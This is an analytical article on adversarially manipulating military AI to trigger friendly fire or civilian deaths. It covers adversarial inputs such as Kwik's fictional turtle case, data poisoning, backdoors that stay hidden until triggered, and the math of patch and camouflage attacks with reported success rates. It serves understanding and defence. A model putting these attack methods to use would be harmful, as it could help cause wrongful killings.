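# Adversarial manipulation of hastily fielded military AI and deliberately triggered incidents

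## What does it mean to manipulate a military AI system?

Manipulating a military AI system means making it err through its inputs, data or training, without taking full control of it. Armed forces use machine learning, which builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules, in weapons that find their own targets and in software that proposes targets to people. Systems built this way make mistakes their developers did not foresee. An opponent who learns how to provoke those mistakes may be able to turn them against the force that owns the system, or against civilians.

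Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute, illustrates this possibility with a fictional case in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Lieber Institute, 2024). An army, Alpha, occupies a small town and guards it with AI-powered sentry guns that have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. One Friday the guns kill dozens of civilians on their way home from the market. Each victim is holding a turtle figurine that a vendor gave away that morning. Public outrage forces Alpha to withdraw all its guns. Weeks later, investigators conclude that Alpha's opponent, Beta, 3D-printed the turtles, smuggled them into town and had them handed out. A pattern on the shells, invisible to people, caused the guns' software to classify each turtle as a rifle and its carrier as a combatant.

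Alpha is the deployer, the armed force that owns and uses the AI system. Beta is the adversary, the party that tries to manipulate it. The turtle is an adversarial input, meaning an object, image or signal designed to make a trained model give a wrong output. The killing is a triggered incident, meaning friendly fire or civilian harm that an adversary deliberately causes through the deployer's own system. Beta caused it without touching the guns or breaking into their software. Kwik's scenario is fictional, but in 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did print a turtle that Google's image classifier classified as a rifle. Their result doesn't show that the same attack would work on a sentry gun.

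### From an image to a shot

To build a target recogniser, developers collect many images and have people label each one, for example as a tank, tractor or rifle. The model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. During training, the model guesses the label for an image, and a program compares the guess with the label people gave it and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this over the whole collection many times. Nobody writes down what a tank looks like. The finished model contains statistical associations between patterns of pixels and labels, and some of them are odd. Kwik noted in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024) that a model can reach the right answer using features that are irrelevant or that people cannot perceive.

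In use, the model receives a camera frame, or a reading of heat or movement, and returns a score for each of its labels. Suppose a sentry gun's model returns 0.91 for "rifle" and 0.05 for "umbrella", with the rest spread over other labels. The label with the highest score becomes the output, and that score is the confidence. Other software, usually a simple rule written by people, then turns the label and confidence into an action, such as tracking anything labelled "rifle" above 0.5 and firing above 0.9. That rule matters as much as the faulty label in the turtle story, where the guns kill because somebody decided that a person carrying a rifle is a combatant.

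The confidence score measures how strongly an image fits the model's learned associations, not the chance that the label is true. A classifier labeled the MIT turtle a "rifle" with around 90% confidence. Requiring a higher score before firing removes many ordinary mistakes but may do little against an adversarial input, because its designer can aim for a high score.

A false positive occurs when the system treats something that is not a lawful enemy target as one, and a false negative occurs when it fails to recognise a real enemy target. For a given model, raising the threshold for identifying a target generally reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Both kinds of error can occur without an adversary. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (November 2026) reported a test by the US company Vals AI in which leading AI systems flagged civilians, medical personnel and ambulances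 as strike targets. In one comparison, 14 systems received the same AI-generated image, first with a prompt describing a realistic scene of wounded people and medics, and then with a prompt saying that the picture came from a computer game.

A targeted attack aims to make a system produce a particular wrong output, while an untargeted attack aims only to make the output wrong. Kwik observes that untargeted attacks are easier. A soldier who wants a weapon to overlook him does not care whether the software labels him "bush" or "civilian". Beta's task was harder because the gun fires only on certain labels, and the turtle had to trigger one of them. An untargeted attack can also kill civilians, but the adversary has little control over who dies or whether anyone does, so most triggered incidents would require a targeted attack.

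### Jamming, hijacking, decoys and manipulation

Most of the ways armies interfere with each other's equipment have nothing to do with machine learning. Jamming drowns out a signal that the system needs, such as a radio link to its operator or satellite navigation. A jammed drone may get lost, but its software still recognises a tank as well as before. Hijacking goes much further, because an intruder breaks into the system and controls the weapon for as long as the access lasts.

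An ordinary decoy works by resemblance. An inflatable tank fools a camera because it looks like a tank, and it would fool a sentry with binoculars for the same reason. Manipulating learned behaviour exploits associations that the model has learned and a human observer does not share. The two can overlap, since an adversary could build a decoy tank and then tune its paint against a particular model. In practice, soldiers can often guess which decoys will work by looking at them, but they cannot guess which patterns will make a model err.

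Adversarial inputs require access only to the surroundings a weapon observes, not to the weapon itself. Poisoning is the corruption of the data or the model during development so that the finished system errs. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears, so the system passes its tests and performs normally in service until then. Most military models learn from a fixed collection of data and then stop, but some keep learning after deployment and can still be poisoned then. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that an adversary can distort what such a system observes in the field and so create weaknesses in how it adapts.

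Deployers test their systems, and a good test record is reassuring about the wrong thing if the tests cover only natural variation: rain, dust, dusk, an odd viewing angle. Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps working correctly when someone is choosing inputs to make it fail. A little notation makes the gap plain. Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its true label, $f$ the model, and $L$ a measure of error that grows as the output gets worse. Tests under natural conditions estimate the average error,

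$$E[L(f(x), y)],$$

while adversarial robustness concerns

$$E[\max_{\delta \in S} L(f(x+\delta), y)],$$

where $\delta$ is a change to the image and $S$ is the set of changes within the adversary's power. A rare failure barely moves the first quantity. It can dominate the second, because the adversary picks the change that does the most damage. Everything then depends on what belongs in $S$, and for that the deployer needs a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, can change and wants.

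A system can have one kind of robustness and completely lack the other. A human observer is more likely to mistake a tractor for a tank in a blizzard than in sunshine, for obvious reasons. In Kwik's comparison, a model might cope with the heaviest snowstorm and then fail because of a bumper sticker. Alpha's guns had a perfect record with the villagers until the Friday of the turtles, but nobody could have learned from that record what Beta could do.

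Suppose, for illustration, that the guns inspect 2,000 people a day and wrongly identify one in 10,000 as armed. They would produce a false positive about every five days, at no particular time or place. Someone with a working adversarial pattern can choose the day and the street, and the error will recur for person after person who carries the pattern.

An accident is harm from an error that nobody set out to cause. It can look identical to a triggered incident, because the same guns fire on the same sort of people. Only evidence about the adversary's conduct can distinguish them. Alpha's investigators had bodies, figurines and several weeks, but real investigators may have less to work with. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that weapons operating with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds. A triggered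 incident could then pass for a malfunction indefinitely. A malfunction could also be mistaken for a triggered incident, because a deployer embarrassed by it has a motive to blame the enemy.

### Who decides to fire

Alpha's sentry guns are autonomous weapons because, once activated, they select and engage targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the US military, in its Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, define the term in almost the same words, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Its meaning is still disputed, however, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats this dispute as a critical gap in the Pentagon's plans. US policy also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels" of human judgment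 over the use of force, but it is not entirely clear which levels are appropriate.

A decision-support system analyses data and proposes targets or actions to people, who then decide. An adversary can cause a wrongful strike through such a system only if the software is misled and a person accepts the result. The protection that person adds depends on what the screen shows. An officer who sees a photograph of a villager with a toy turtle will probably refuse to fire, but one who sees only a red marker reading "armed, 91%" has no information except the manipulated output.

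Military writers describe a person who must approve each strike as "in the loop", and one who watches and can only intervene as "on the loop". Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) cautions that these are not agreed legal categories, and that the actual degree of control depends on the system's design and on whether an operator can step in before it fires. The distinction matters more when someone manipulates the system. An attentive operator who must approve every shot can stop the first one, while a supervisor who can only intervene has to notice a problem, identify it and act before the gun fires. In the turtle case, such a supervisor might well have saved the later victims, though probably not the first.

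### Target selection without a human in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how far this delegation has gone. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and human oversight as still critical in decisions to engage. Both armies routinely use "last-mile" autonomy, in which an operator picks the target and software steers the drone through the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human still decides whether to use the technology.

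One reported exception is a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. In June 2026 the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* that about two years earlier Ukrainian forces had launched ten quadcopters there in a "Terminator mode" that searched an area and attacked what it found. The operators had no connection to the drones and no video from them. Piloted drones sent afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Kokhanovskyy, who is quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). He is the only source for the claim. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, and Ukrainian rules bar AI from the final stage of targeting. Nobody has published a recording of the attack, according to 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, a Ukrainian report that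 also quotes a serving major in a drone regiment as saying that his unit does not use fully autonomous drones. The test may have happened as described, but the deaths are an inference from what the piloted drones found.

The evidence for the Russian case is better. On July 6, 2026, about six small Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front. One failed to get round a nearby building and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. *The New York Times* published an investigation on August 24 that drew on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage. According to Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), they concluded that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station and that its software then chose what to hit, probably propane tanks.

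They had several reasons. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, civilian modules that cost a few hundred dollars, inside Molniya wreckage. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that the missing antenna proves little by itself, because a drone can follow a pre-programmed route without choosing anything. The contents of the computer are stronger evidence. Ukrainian officials said the module was unencrypted, and that experts could read both the terrain images it used for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the system had been trained to attack.

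Outsiders confirmed part of this. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reported that journalists saw and photographed the modules in two other drones that had not exploded, and that Nvidia confirmed the photographs showed its product. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the *Times* article, and the description of the code comes from one side in the war. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians, though in Rzeczpospolita's version her judgement depends on the findings holding up. The deaths and the type of hardware are well established, but the claim that this drone selected its own target is a strong inference by Ukrainian investigators.

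No one alleges manipulation in these accounts. Russia attacked the petrol station deliberately, and the three people died because the drone flew badly at the end, which is a different failure from mistaking a person for a propane tank. The strike is relevant to manipulation because the drone had no radio link. Defenders have no control signal to jam on such a drone, and no operator is watching who might notice a mistake and call off the attack. One of the few remaining ways to influence the drone is to change what its camera picks up as it approaches.

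Such weapons are spreading despite their faults. Digital Trends reported that Ukraine has tested autonomous target selection against fuel stores and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. Ukraine's former defence minister said the tests killed no civilians. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, said in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) that by December 2026 Russia was using AI-equipped drones against Kyiv as well as Zaporizhzhia. He added that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors. These errors are unintentional, but an adversary who wanted to cause them deliberately would benefit from knowing which objects the weapon attacks. According to the Ukrainian account, specialists at Zaporizhzhia found a list of those objects on a computer recovered from the wreckage.

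## What would an adversary gain by causing friendly fire or civilian deaths?

An adversary who triggers friendly fire destroys the deployer's equipment without using its own weapons. One who triggers civilian deaths may cause the deployer to lose local support or withdraw a whole fleet. An adversary might want other things from a weapon's mistakes, and most are easier to get than these two. Kwik sorts the possibilities by aim. He assumes that the adversary wants a military advantage over the deployer, which leaves out terrorists and third parties hoping to start a war between others. He calls an adversary "agnostic" if it doesn't care which wrong result it gets.

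| Aim | What the adversary wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | The weapon attacks its owner's forces | A poisoned system labels the deployer's tanks as enemy tanks and fires on them |
| Civilian false positive | The weapon attacks civilians | Someone hands out patterned bags at a market, and a sentry gun shoots the villagers carrying them |
| Agnostic false positive | The weapon wastes fire on anything else | A drone swarm shoots at barrels, trees or buses while the adversary's column advances |
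| Specific false negative | The weapon holds fire because of one particular wrong output | A system that cancels strikes near civilians detects dozens of non-existent people on the roof of a military compound |
| Agnostic false negative | The weapon overlooks the adversary's forces, under any label | Soldiers sew patches onto their uniforms, and the system stops classifying them as soldiers |
| Random drop | The weapon makes more errors of any kind | Intruder drones join a surveillance swarm and send it false messages |

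Kwik describes the swarm intruders in his Lieber Institute article and adds that neither side might be able to predict the outcome. An adversary can also combine aims, for instance by hiding its own soldiers from a weapon and turning it on its owner.

An adversary can exploit the restraint that lawyers want built into these weapons by making them misclassify specific targets as protected. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* describes a scenario in which a convoy of uncrewed vehicles causes an enemy algorithm to treat it as legally protected. The algorithm holds fire, and the convoy gets deep into contested territory to release its attack drones.

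### Turning weapons on their owner

Before Kwik's classification, Scharre (2016) wrote in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that adversaries would have "strong incentives" to turn autonomous weapons on friendly forces, either with malware or by exploiting the weapons' predictable behaviour. A soldier who hears "attack friendly forces" over the radio will probably recognise it as a ruse, but an autonomous weapon lacks that common sense and could keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type may share the flaw, so Scharre warned of "mass fratricide" (killing one's own side on a large scale).

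Accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq suggest that an adversary who caused one friendly-fire incident could gain much more than the loss of one aircraft. American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a Tornado and, a little over a week later, a US Navy F/A-18. These were two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign. The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot battery's radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the battery and destroyed the radar. The Army also put its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic engagements.

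Still, nobody manipulated the Patriots, and Scharre acknowledges that the losses did not change the course of the war. He credits the human operators with stopping each failure before it spread. An adversary who manipulates a weapon that people can halt quickly should expect to cause a few losses and some lasting suspicion. Mass fratricide would require weapons that nobody is watching, or a flaw that appears in many weapons at once.

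### Drawing fire elsewhere

When a military fires at the wrong target, that shot does not hit the adversary. Kwik gives a historical example from the Second World War, when the British used false intelligence reports to trick Germany into bombing civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. He presumes that the British wanted to draw the bombs away from military targets and did not want English homes destroyed.

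Britain's deception against Germany's V-weapons shows how this could work, although the British were mainly trying to protect crowded central London. John Masterman, who oversaw Britain's double agents, described it in *The Double-Cross System*. When V-1 flying bombs began to arrive in June 1944, the Germans needed reports from England to correct their aim, and the agents they relied on were working for Britain. Most of the bombs were falling two or three miles short of Trafalgar Square. The agents therefore exaggerated the number landing north and west of London and, where possible, kept quiet about those in the south and east. If the Germans believed they were overshooting, they would shorten the range further. The agents could not lie about everything, because news of a hit on somewhere like St Paul's Cathedral would soon reach Germany.

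The agents had to lie differently about the V-2 rockets that followed, because the Germans could calculate when each one landed. The agents reported real damage in central London but gave the times of rockets that had fallen five to eight miles short. Between January 20 and February 17, 1945, the average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week.

Masterman claimed a share in saving "many thousands of lives". He relied on a scientist's estimate of how many more people would have died if the rockets had landed five miles further west. The scientist did not know about the deception and attributed the shift to German miscalculation, so his figure estimates the lives saved by the shift but doesn't prove that the agents caused it.

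The British cared where the bombs fell, so the case doesn't fit neatly with an "agnostic" aim. They accepted that some civilians would die in place of others. The Chiefs of Staff reasoned that the bombs had to land somewhere, but the Cabinet at first rejected the plan, calling it "a serious matter to assume any direct degree of responsibility" for the areas affected. The method also depended on the Germans not knowing where the bombs were landing, and a deployer whose drones send back no video has a similar weakness.

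### Making the deployer look guilty

Civilian deaths can help an adversary because people blame the side that fired. Kwik expects the effect to be stronger when an occupier's own guns seem to be out of control. No one has measured that, but researchers have measured how people respond to ordinary civilian casualties.

*Who Takes the Blame?* (Condra and Shapiro, 2012) used geolocated records of violence in Iraq from 2004 to 2009 and found that insurgent attacks increased after Coalition forces killed civilians and decreased after insurgents did. A 2010 draft by Condra and Shapiro with the same title found that the effect lasted under four weeks and was strongest in mixed and highly urban districts. Information may be one channel. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) found that Iraqis gave Coalition forces fewer tips after those forces inadvertently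 killed civilians, and more after insurgents killed them. The Coalition evidently lost tips even though it had not intended the deaths, which matters here because a manipulated deployer would not intend them either.

The pattern differs from war to war. For Afghanistan, *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) found a slower increase in violence, with no short-run effect and no sign that deaths in one area provoked attacks in another. It found no similar reaction in Iraq. An adversary therefore can't count on one massacre to increase violence across a whole country. It could more plausibly gain a few weeks of extra attacks and fewer informers near the site of the shooting.

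The political gain could be larger. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) point out that a weapon that breaks international law may implicate its makers and the government that activated it in war crimes, and they expect adversaries to exploit this. The tactic works best against a government that cares about such accusations. Russia, for example, kept using AI-equipped drones after the deaths in Zaporizhzhia.

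### Making the deployer give up the weapon

An adversary may not need to kill anyone, because a system's owner may stop using it if it behaves strangely enough. Kwik regards random drop as particularly effective for this. Identical weapons usually run the same model, so after one unexplained error the deployer has to ask whether every other copy would do the same, and commanders may no longer be confident that they can attack lawfully with them. An adversary who discredits a sentry gun's software can therefore put every gun that runs it out of use, not just one.

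A movement nobody had ordered was enough to damage the reputation of the US Army's SWORDS, a small remote-controlled robot with a machine gun, even though it was neither autonomous nor under attack. The Army sent three to Iraq in 2007. Kevin Fahey, who ran its ground combat programmes, said that a gun had moved without a command and that "everybody lost confidence in it", although none had fired on its own. Early news stories said the Army had pulled the robots out of Iraq. The manufacturer called the scare an urban legend and said that they were still deployed, as Gizmodo reported in a correction. But the Army never fielded the 80 more robots it had wanted.

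Armies do not always withdraw a weapon after such an incident, because they tolerate faults in equipment they badly need. The Patriots stayed in Iraq after one shot down the Tornado. The standby order did not prevent the second loss, because an operator reacting to a false missile warning brought a battery to "ready" without realising that it would then fire automatically. Random drop should work best on a weapon that is new, politically sensitive and easy to do without.

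### Why specific aims are harder

Specific aims are harder for the same reason that targeted attacks are: fewer wrong outputs will do. Let $W$ be the set of all wrong labels a model could give an object, and $T$ the smaller set that would make the weapon do what the adversary wants. Then

$$P(\text{label} \in T) \le P(\text{label} \in W).$$

For a soldier who wants to be overlooked, $T$ is nearly all of $W$. For a villager's patterned bag, $T$ is a much smaller part of $W$. Suppose, for illustration, that the pattern causes a wrong label 60% of the time, and that the gun fires on one in ten of those wrong labels. The pattern would then trigger the gun 6% of the times a villager carries it into view. A skilled designer can raise that rate by optimising the pattern for a particular label, but that takes more work and probably more knowledge of the model.

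Kwik thinks an adversary that wants a weapon both to spare its own soldiers and to attack the deployer's would perhaps need a backdoor. Without a trigger to keep the fault hidden, the deployer would soon notice its systems destroying each other.

Manipulation is therefore most likely to make a weapon fail to detect soldiers or become less accurate overall. The loss of accuracy could kill civilians, but those deaths would not count as triggered incidents because nobody would have intended them. Deliberate attacks on civilians should be rarer, and friendly fire triggered on command should be rarer still.

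The consequences of failure matter as well as the difficulty. A soldier may be shot if his camouflage patch fails, but an adversary who fails to trigger a false positive with a patterned toy turtle loses little and can try another pattern. The adversary might therefore try to get a civilian misidentified as a target even when the odds of success are lower than a soldier would accept for camouflage.

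### When another method would serve better

Hiding from the AI would often serve an adversary better than causing friendly fire, even if the goal is to destroy the deployer's equipment. In Kwik's Lieber Institute article, soldiers whom an autonomous tank cannot recognise walk up to it and destroy or capture it. This gives them much of what friendly fire would have, and making the tank overlook them is easier than making it shoot at a particular target.

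Jamming requires no knowledge of the weapon's model and can affect many drones at once. Kunertova (2026) argues in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that military AI creates no new kind of vulnerability and that victory depends on dominating the electromagnetic spectrum, the range of radio and other signals that armies use. That is a good reason to jam a drone with a radio link, but a weaker one when the drone has no link to cut, as at Zaporizhzhia. An adversary with a missile in range of a tank will usually fire it, because a direct hit is more dependable than waiting for another weapon to make a mistake. Manipulation becomes attractive when the adversary cannot reach the target itself or wants the deployer to take the blame.

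Blame can shift back to the adversary if it is caught. In the Iraqi data, civilians punished whichever side had killed civilians, so villagers who learned that Beta had planted the turtles might start informing on Beta. *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties* (Condra and Shapiro, 2014) argues that publicising the harm insurgents do to the people they claim to represent can reduce their support. According to the historian Ben Macintyre, quoted in ChiswickW4's *Did MI5 Make More Flying Bombs Land on Putney?*, MI5 had a similar worry and destroyed the agents' message traffic in case people in south London learned that they had been sacrificed to protect the centre. Getting caught also reveals the method, so the deployer knows what pattern to search for and what fault to repair.

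But an investigation may expose the adversary too late. If local anger lasts less than four weeks and the investigation takes longer, the adversary will already have benefited from the extra attacks and the informers' silence. The 2012 study also found no anti-insurgent reaction in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular, so an adversary with loyal supporters may keep their support even after being found out.

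Weaker parties have the most obvious reasons to accept that risk. Kwik imagines a technical team with a printer holding off a superpower whose weapons cost millions. The team needs no AI weapons of its own, so the superpower cannot attack it the same way. Feldman and colleagues write that a poorly funded group can download a public model and look for weaknesses that may survive in a military system built on it. A weak force may also lack the jammers or missiles that a stronger one would use first.

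Strong forces value deception too. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI in deception. But strong forces can usually get what they want by hiding or misdirecting, and they have more to lose from a scandal over dead civilians. The adversary with the best reason to trigger such deaths would be weak, sure of its supporters' loyalty, and facing a deployer that would be ashamed enough to withdraw. An insurgency that depends on the villagers it would be killing is weak, but it may well lose their support.

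## How can an adversary change what a weapon perceives?

During ordinary training, a program adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its error on a fixed set of images. To find an adversarial pattern for its turtles, Beta would run a similar program that keeps the model fixed and adjusts the image, either to increase the error or to push the output towards a label that Beta has chosen.

### Searching for a pattern

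The loss function, $L$, calculates the error as a single number from the model's scores and a label. For a classifier, the loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the score for that label. If the model gives a picture of a turtle a score of 0.98 for "turtle", the loss is about 0.02. If the score drops to 0.10, the loss rises to about 2.3.

Because the model is a mathematical function, a program can also calculate the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each pixel, how much the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The program shifts every pixel a little in the direction that increases the loss, trims the total change if it exceeds a set limit, and repeats, often hundreds of times. Shifting one pixel has almost no effect, but an image has many thousands of pixels and their effects add up.

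An untargeted attack solves

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(f(x+\delta), y).$$

As before, $x$ is the image, $\delta$ the change to it, $f$ the model, $y$ the true label and $S$ the set of permitted changes. A targeted attack solves

$$\min_{\delta \in S} L(f(x+\delta), y_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the label the adversary wants, such as "rifle". The loss now measures how far the output is from "rifle", so the search reduces it.

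The limits in $S$ depend on what the adversary can alter. In many laboratory experiments $S$ caps the size of the change, $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ small enough that people see no difference. Someone who sticks a patch on a car can use bold colours but can't repaint the street. For a patch, the changed image is

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot p,$$

where $p$ is the pattern, $M$ equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel.

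A weapon also has to find objects before it can label them. Software called a detector draws boxes on the image and gives each box a score for containing an object and scores for what the object is. To hide a car, an adversary searches for a change that lowers the score of the highest-scoring box around it. To create a false target, the adversary must get the detector to report an object and give it the label the adversary wants.

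### From an image file to an object

A pattern that works in an image file often fails once printed. The printer dulls the colours, sun and shade change them again, a side view squashes the shape, and distance removes detail. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) worked with aerial images in which one pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground, so a two-metre decal on a vehicle's roof is only about 36 pixels wide, and the camera averages away detail smaller than a pixel. They also printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found the printer's range about 46% less colourful than their software had assumed.

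Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this problem by including the viewing conditions in the search. They called the method expectation over transformation. For a targeted attack it solves

$$\max_{x'} \; E_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] - \lambda\, E_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big].$$

$T$ is a range of conditions, including camera distance, rotation, lighting and printing errors, and $t$ is one combination drawn at random from $T$. For a solid object, $x$ is the original surface colouring, $x'$ is the altered one, and $t(x')$ is a camera's picture of the altered object under conditions $t$. $P(y_t \mid t(x'))$ is the model's score for the label the attacker wants. The second term penalises visible differences, $d$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

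The first term is the targeted formula, averaged over conditions. In each round the program simulates a batch of views, calculates which change would help most on average, and adjusts the colouring. A pattern that works only from the front does badly in most of the batch, so the search moves away from it. A wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object.

The MIT researchers made their turtle this way, using InceptionV3, a public Google classifier that correctly labelled 78% of images in a standard test. They picked wrong labels at random, "rifle" for a turtle and "espresso" for a baseball, and printed both objects in colour. They then photographed each one 100 times from many viewpoints.

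| Object | Chosen wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of the same objects every time. According to the table, it mislabelled the altered baseball in 90% of photographs, but gave it the label the researchers were targeting in only 59%.

The experiment showed that an adversarial pattern on a solid object can still work when the viewpoint changes, which many people had doubted. It is nine years old and involved two objects and a classifier whose inner workings the researchers could inspect. The classifier also had an easier task than a sentry gun, which has to find a small object in someone's hand from across a street.

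### Hiding people and vehicles

Most of the recent physical tests examine ways to hide something. If this works, it protects the adversary's soldiers or vehicles, but it doesn't directly cause a triggered incident, because nobody gets shot by mistake.

Many military cameras detect heat, so printed colour patterns are of little use against them. As *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains, an infrared camera records the radiation an object emits rather than the light it reflects. Researchers therefore make patterns from materials that look colder or warmer than their surroundings.

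Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, used a computer search to position small squares of aerogel, an insulating material, inside an ordinary-looking coat. Volunteers turned on the spot three, five and seven metres from an infrared camera. YOLOv9, a widely used detector, missed the wearers in 80% of indoor images and 77% of outdoor ones. It missed 27% and 23% when the squares were placed at random, and 7% and 8% when the volunteers wore ordinary coats, so the arrangement mattered as well as the insulation. The effect weakens in hot weather, when the insulated squares are almost as warm as the body.

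Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at China's National University of Defense Technology, say in *AdvDyn* that they aim to help military assets survive on the battlefield. They put patches of foil and insulating tape on people's upper bodies and tested the patches against an older detector, YOLOv5. The patches hid people in 94% of indoor images at two to eight metres. Outdoors, they hid people in 82% of images against vegetation and 53% among buildings.

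A tape pattern tuned for vegetation hid people in 91% of images there but only 31% in the city. The team therefore built a panel of 24 cells whose heat emission changes with a small voltage, so that the wearer could switch patterns. The panel hid people in 82% of images in vegetation and 56% in the city, less in each setting than the tape pattern tuned for it.

The two teams' percentages aren't directly comparable, because Zhu and colleagues counted a person as detected only if the score exceeded 0.7, while Chen and colleagues used 0.3. Hiding is easier at a higher threshold, because a pattern doesn't have to lower the score as much. Both teams worked mostly at short range, within the distance a person can throw a stone, and a weapon would normally see its target from much farther away.

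The evidence is weaker for vehicles seen from the air. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) printed patches about 1.2 metres long, laid them on car roofs and filmed them from a height of about 40 metres. They had full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv3. The patches cut its average score for the cars to between 20% and 34% of normal. Results varied more from a drone at 60 metres, where one patched car in the sun kept 75% of its score. Patches on the ground around the car worked best in simulation, but in the street they worked less well than roof patches.

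These figures are reductions in the score, so whether the car goes undetected depends on the threshold. Part of the reduction probably comes from simply covering the roof. In Woo and Lee's simulations, a random patch there cut scores by 29%, compared with 73% for an optimised one.

Shrestha and colleagues compared every adversarial decal with an unoptimised one of the same size. Against the four detectors they tried, having any decal on the roof accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success. The optimised pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points.

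Their decals worked better in simulation against software that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle, but only at close range. With the camera almost directly overhead, one model failed in 69% of cases at 19 to 30 metres and in under 4% at 50 to 63 metres. At viewing angles more than 60 degrees from vertical, the decal never worked.

They also photographed printed decals on toy vehicles, scaling the distances to match. None of the 21 attempts within the simulated range of heights succeeded. If the true success rate were above 13.3%, 21 failures in a row would have had less than a 5% chance, since $1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.133$. The test is too small to rule out a low success rate, but it does not support the idea that a decal reliably hides a truck from a drone.

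*SAIPAS* (2025) simulated an attack on radar using four corner reflectors, metal shapes that send a strong echo back to the radar. The reflectors caused one recognition model to misidentify the target 69.1% of the time. This was also an evasion attack, and it assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

### What the attacker has to know

Calculating a gradient requires the model's internal numbers. Researchers call an attack with access to those numbers white-box, and one without it black-box. An adversary might get white-box access by capturing a weapon. Ukrainian officials say the computer in the Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted.

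An adversary without access to the model can design its pattern using a substitute model. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for a NATO-affiliated centre, explains that an input designed to confuse one model can have a similar effect on another, a property called transferability. This is probably because models trained on similar images for the same task learn some of the same associations. Because good military images are scarce and public models are free, armies may build on public models, which would make a substitute easier to find. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested how far publicly available models and datasets could be used to recognise people and vehicles in a military setting.

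It is hard to predict whether a pattern designed to fool one detector will also fool another. Chen and colleagues designed their infrared pattern using YOLOv5, then tested it in software on six other detectors.

| Detector | People the pattern hid |
|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (used in the design) | 81% |
| RetinaNet | 86% |
| SSD | 82% |
| YOLOv3 (modified) | 79% |
| Faster R-CNN | 60% |
| DETR | 50% |
| YOLOv8 | 24% |

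The pattern, developed using YOLOv5, worked slightly better on two other detectors than on YOLOv5 itself. But it failed about three times in four on YOLOv8, a later model in the same family. An adversary that guessed wrong about which model a weapon used, or didn't know about a software update, could find its camouflage nearly useless.

One way to improve the odds is to design the pattern on several models at once. Zhu and colleagues did this by adding up the detectors' scores for the person and searching for an arrangement that lowered the total,

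$$\min_{z} \sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k(z),$$

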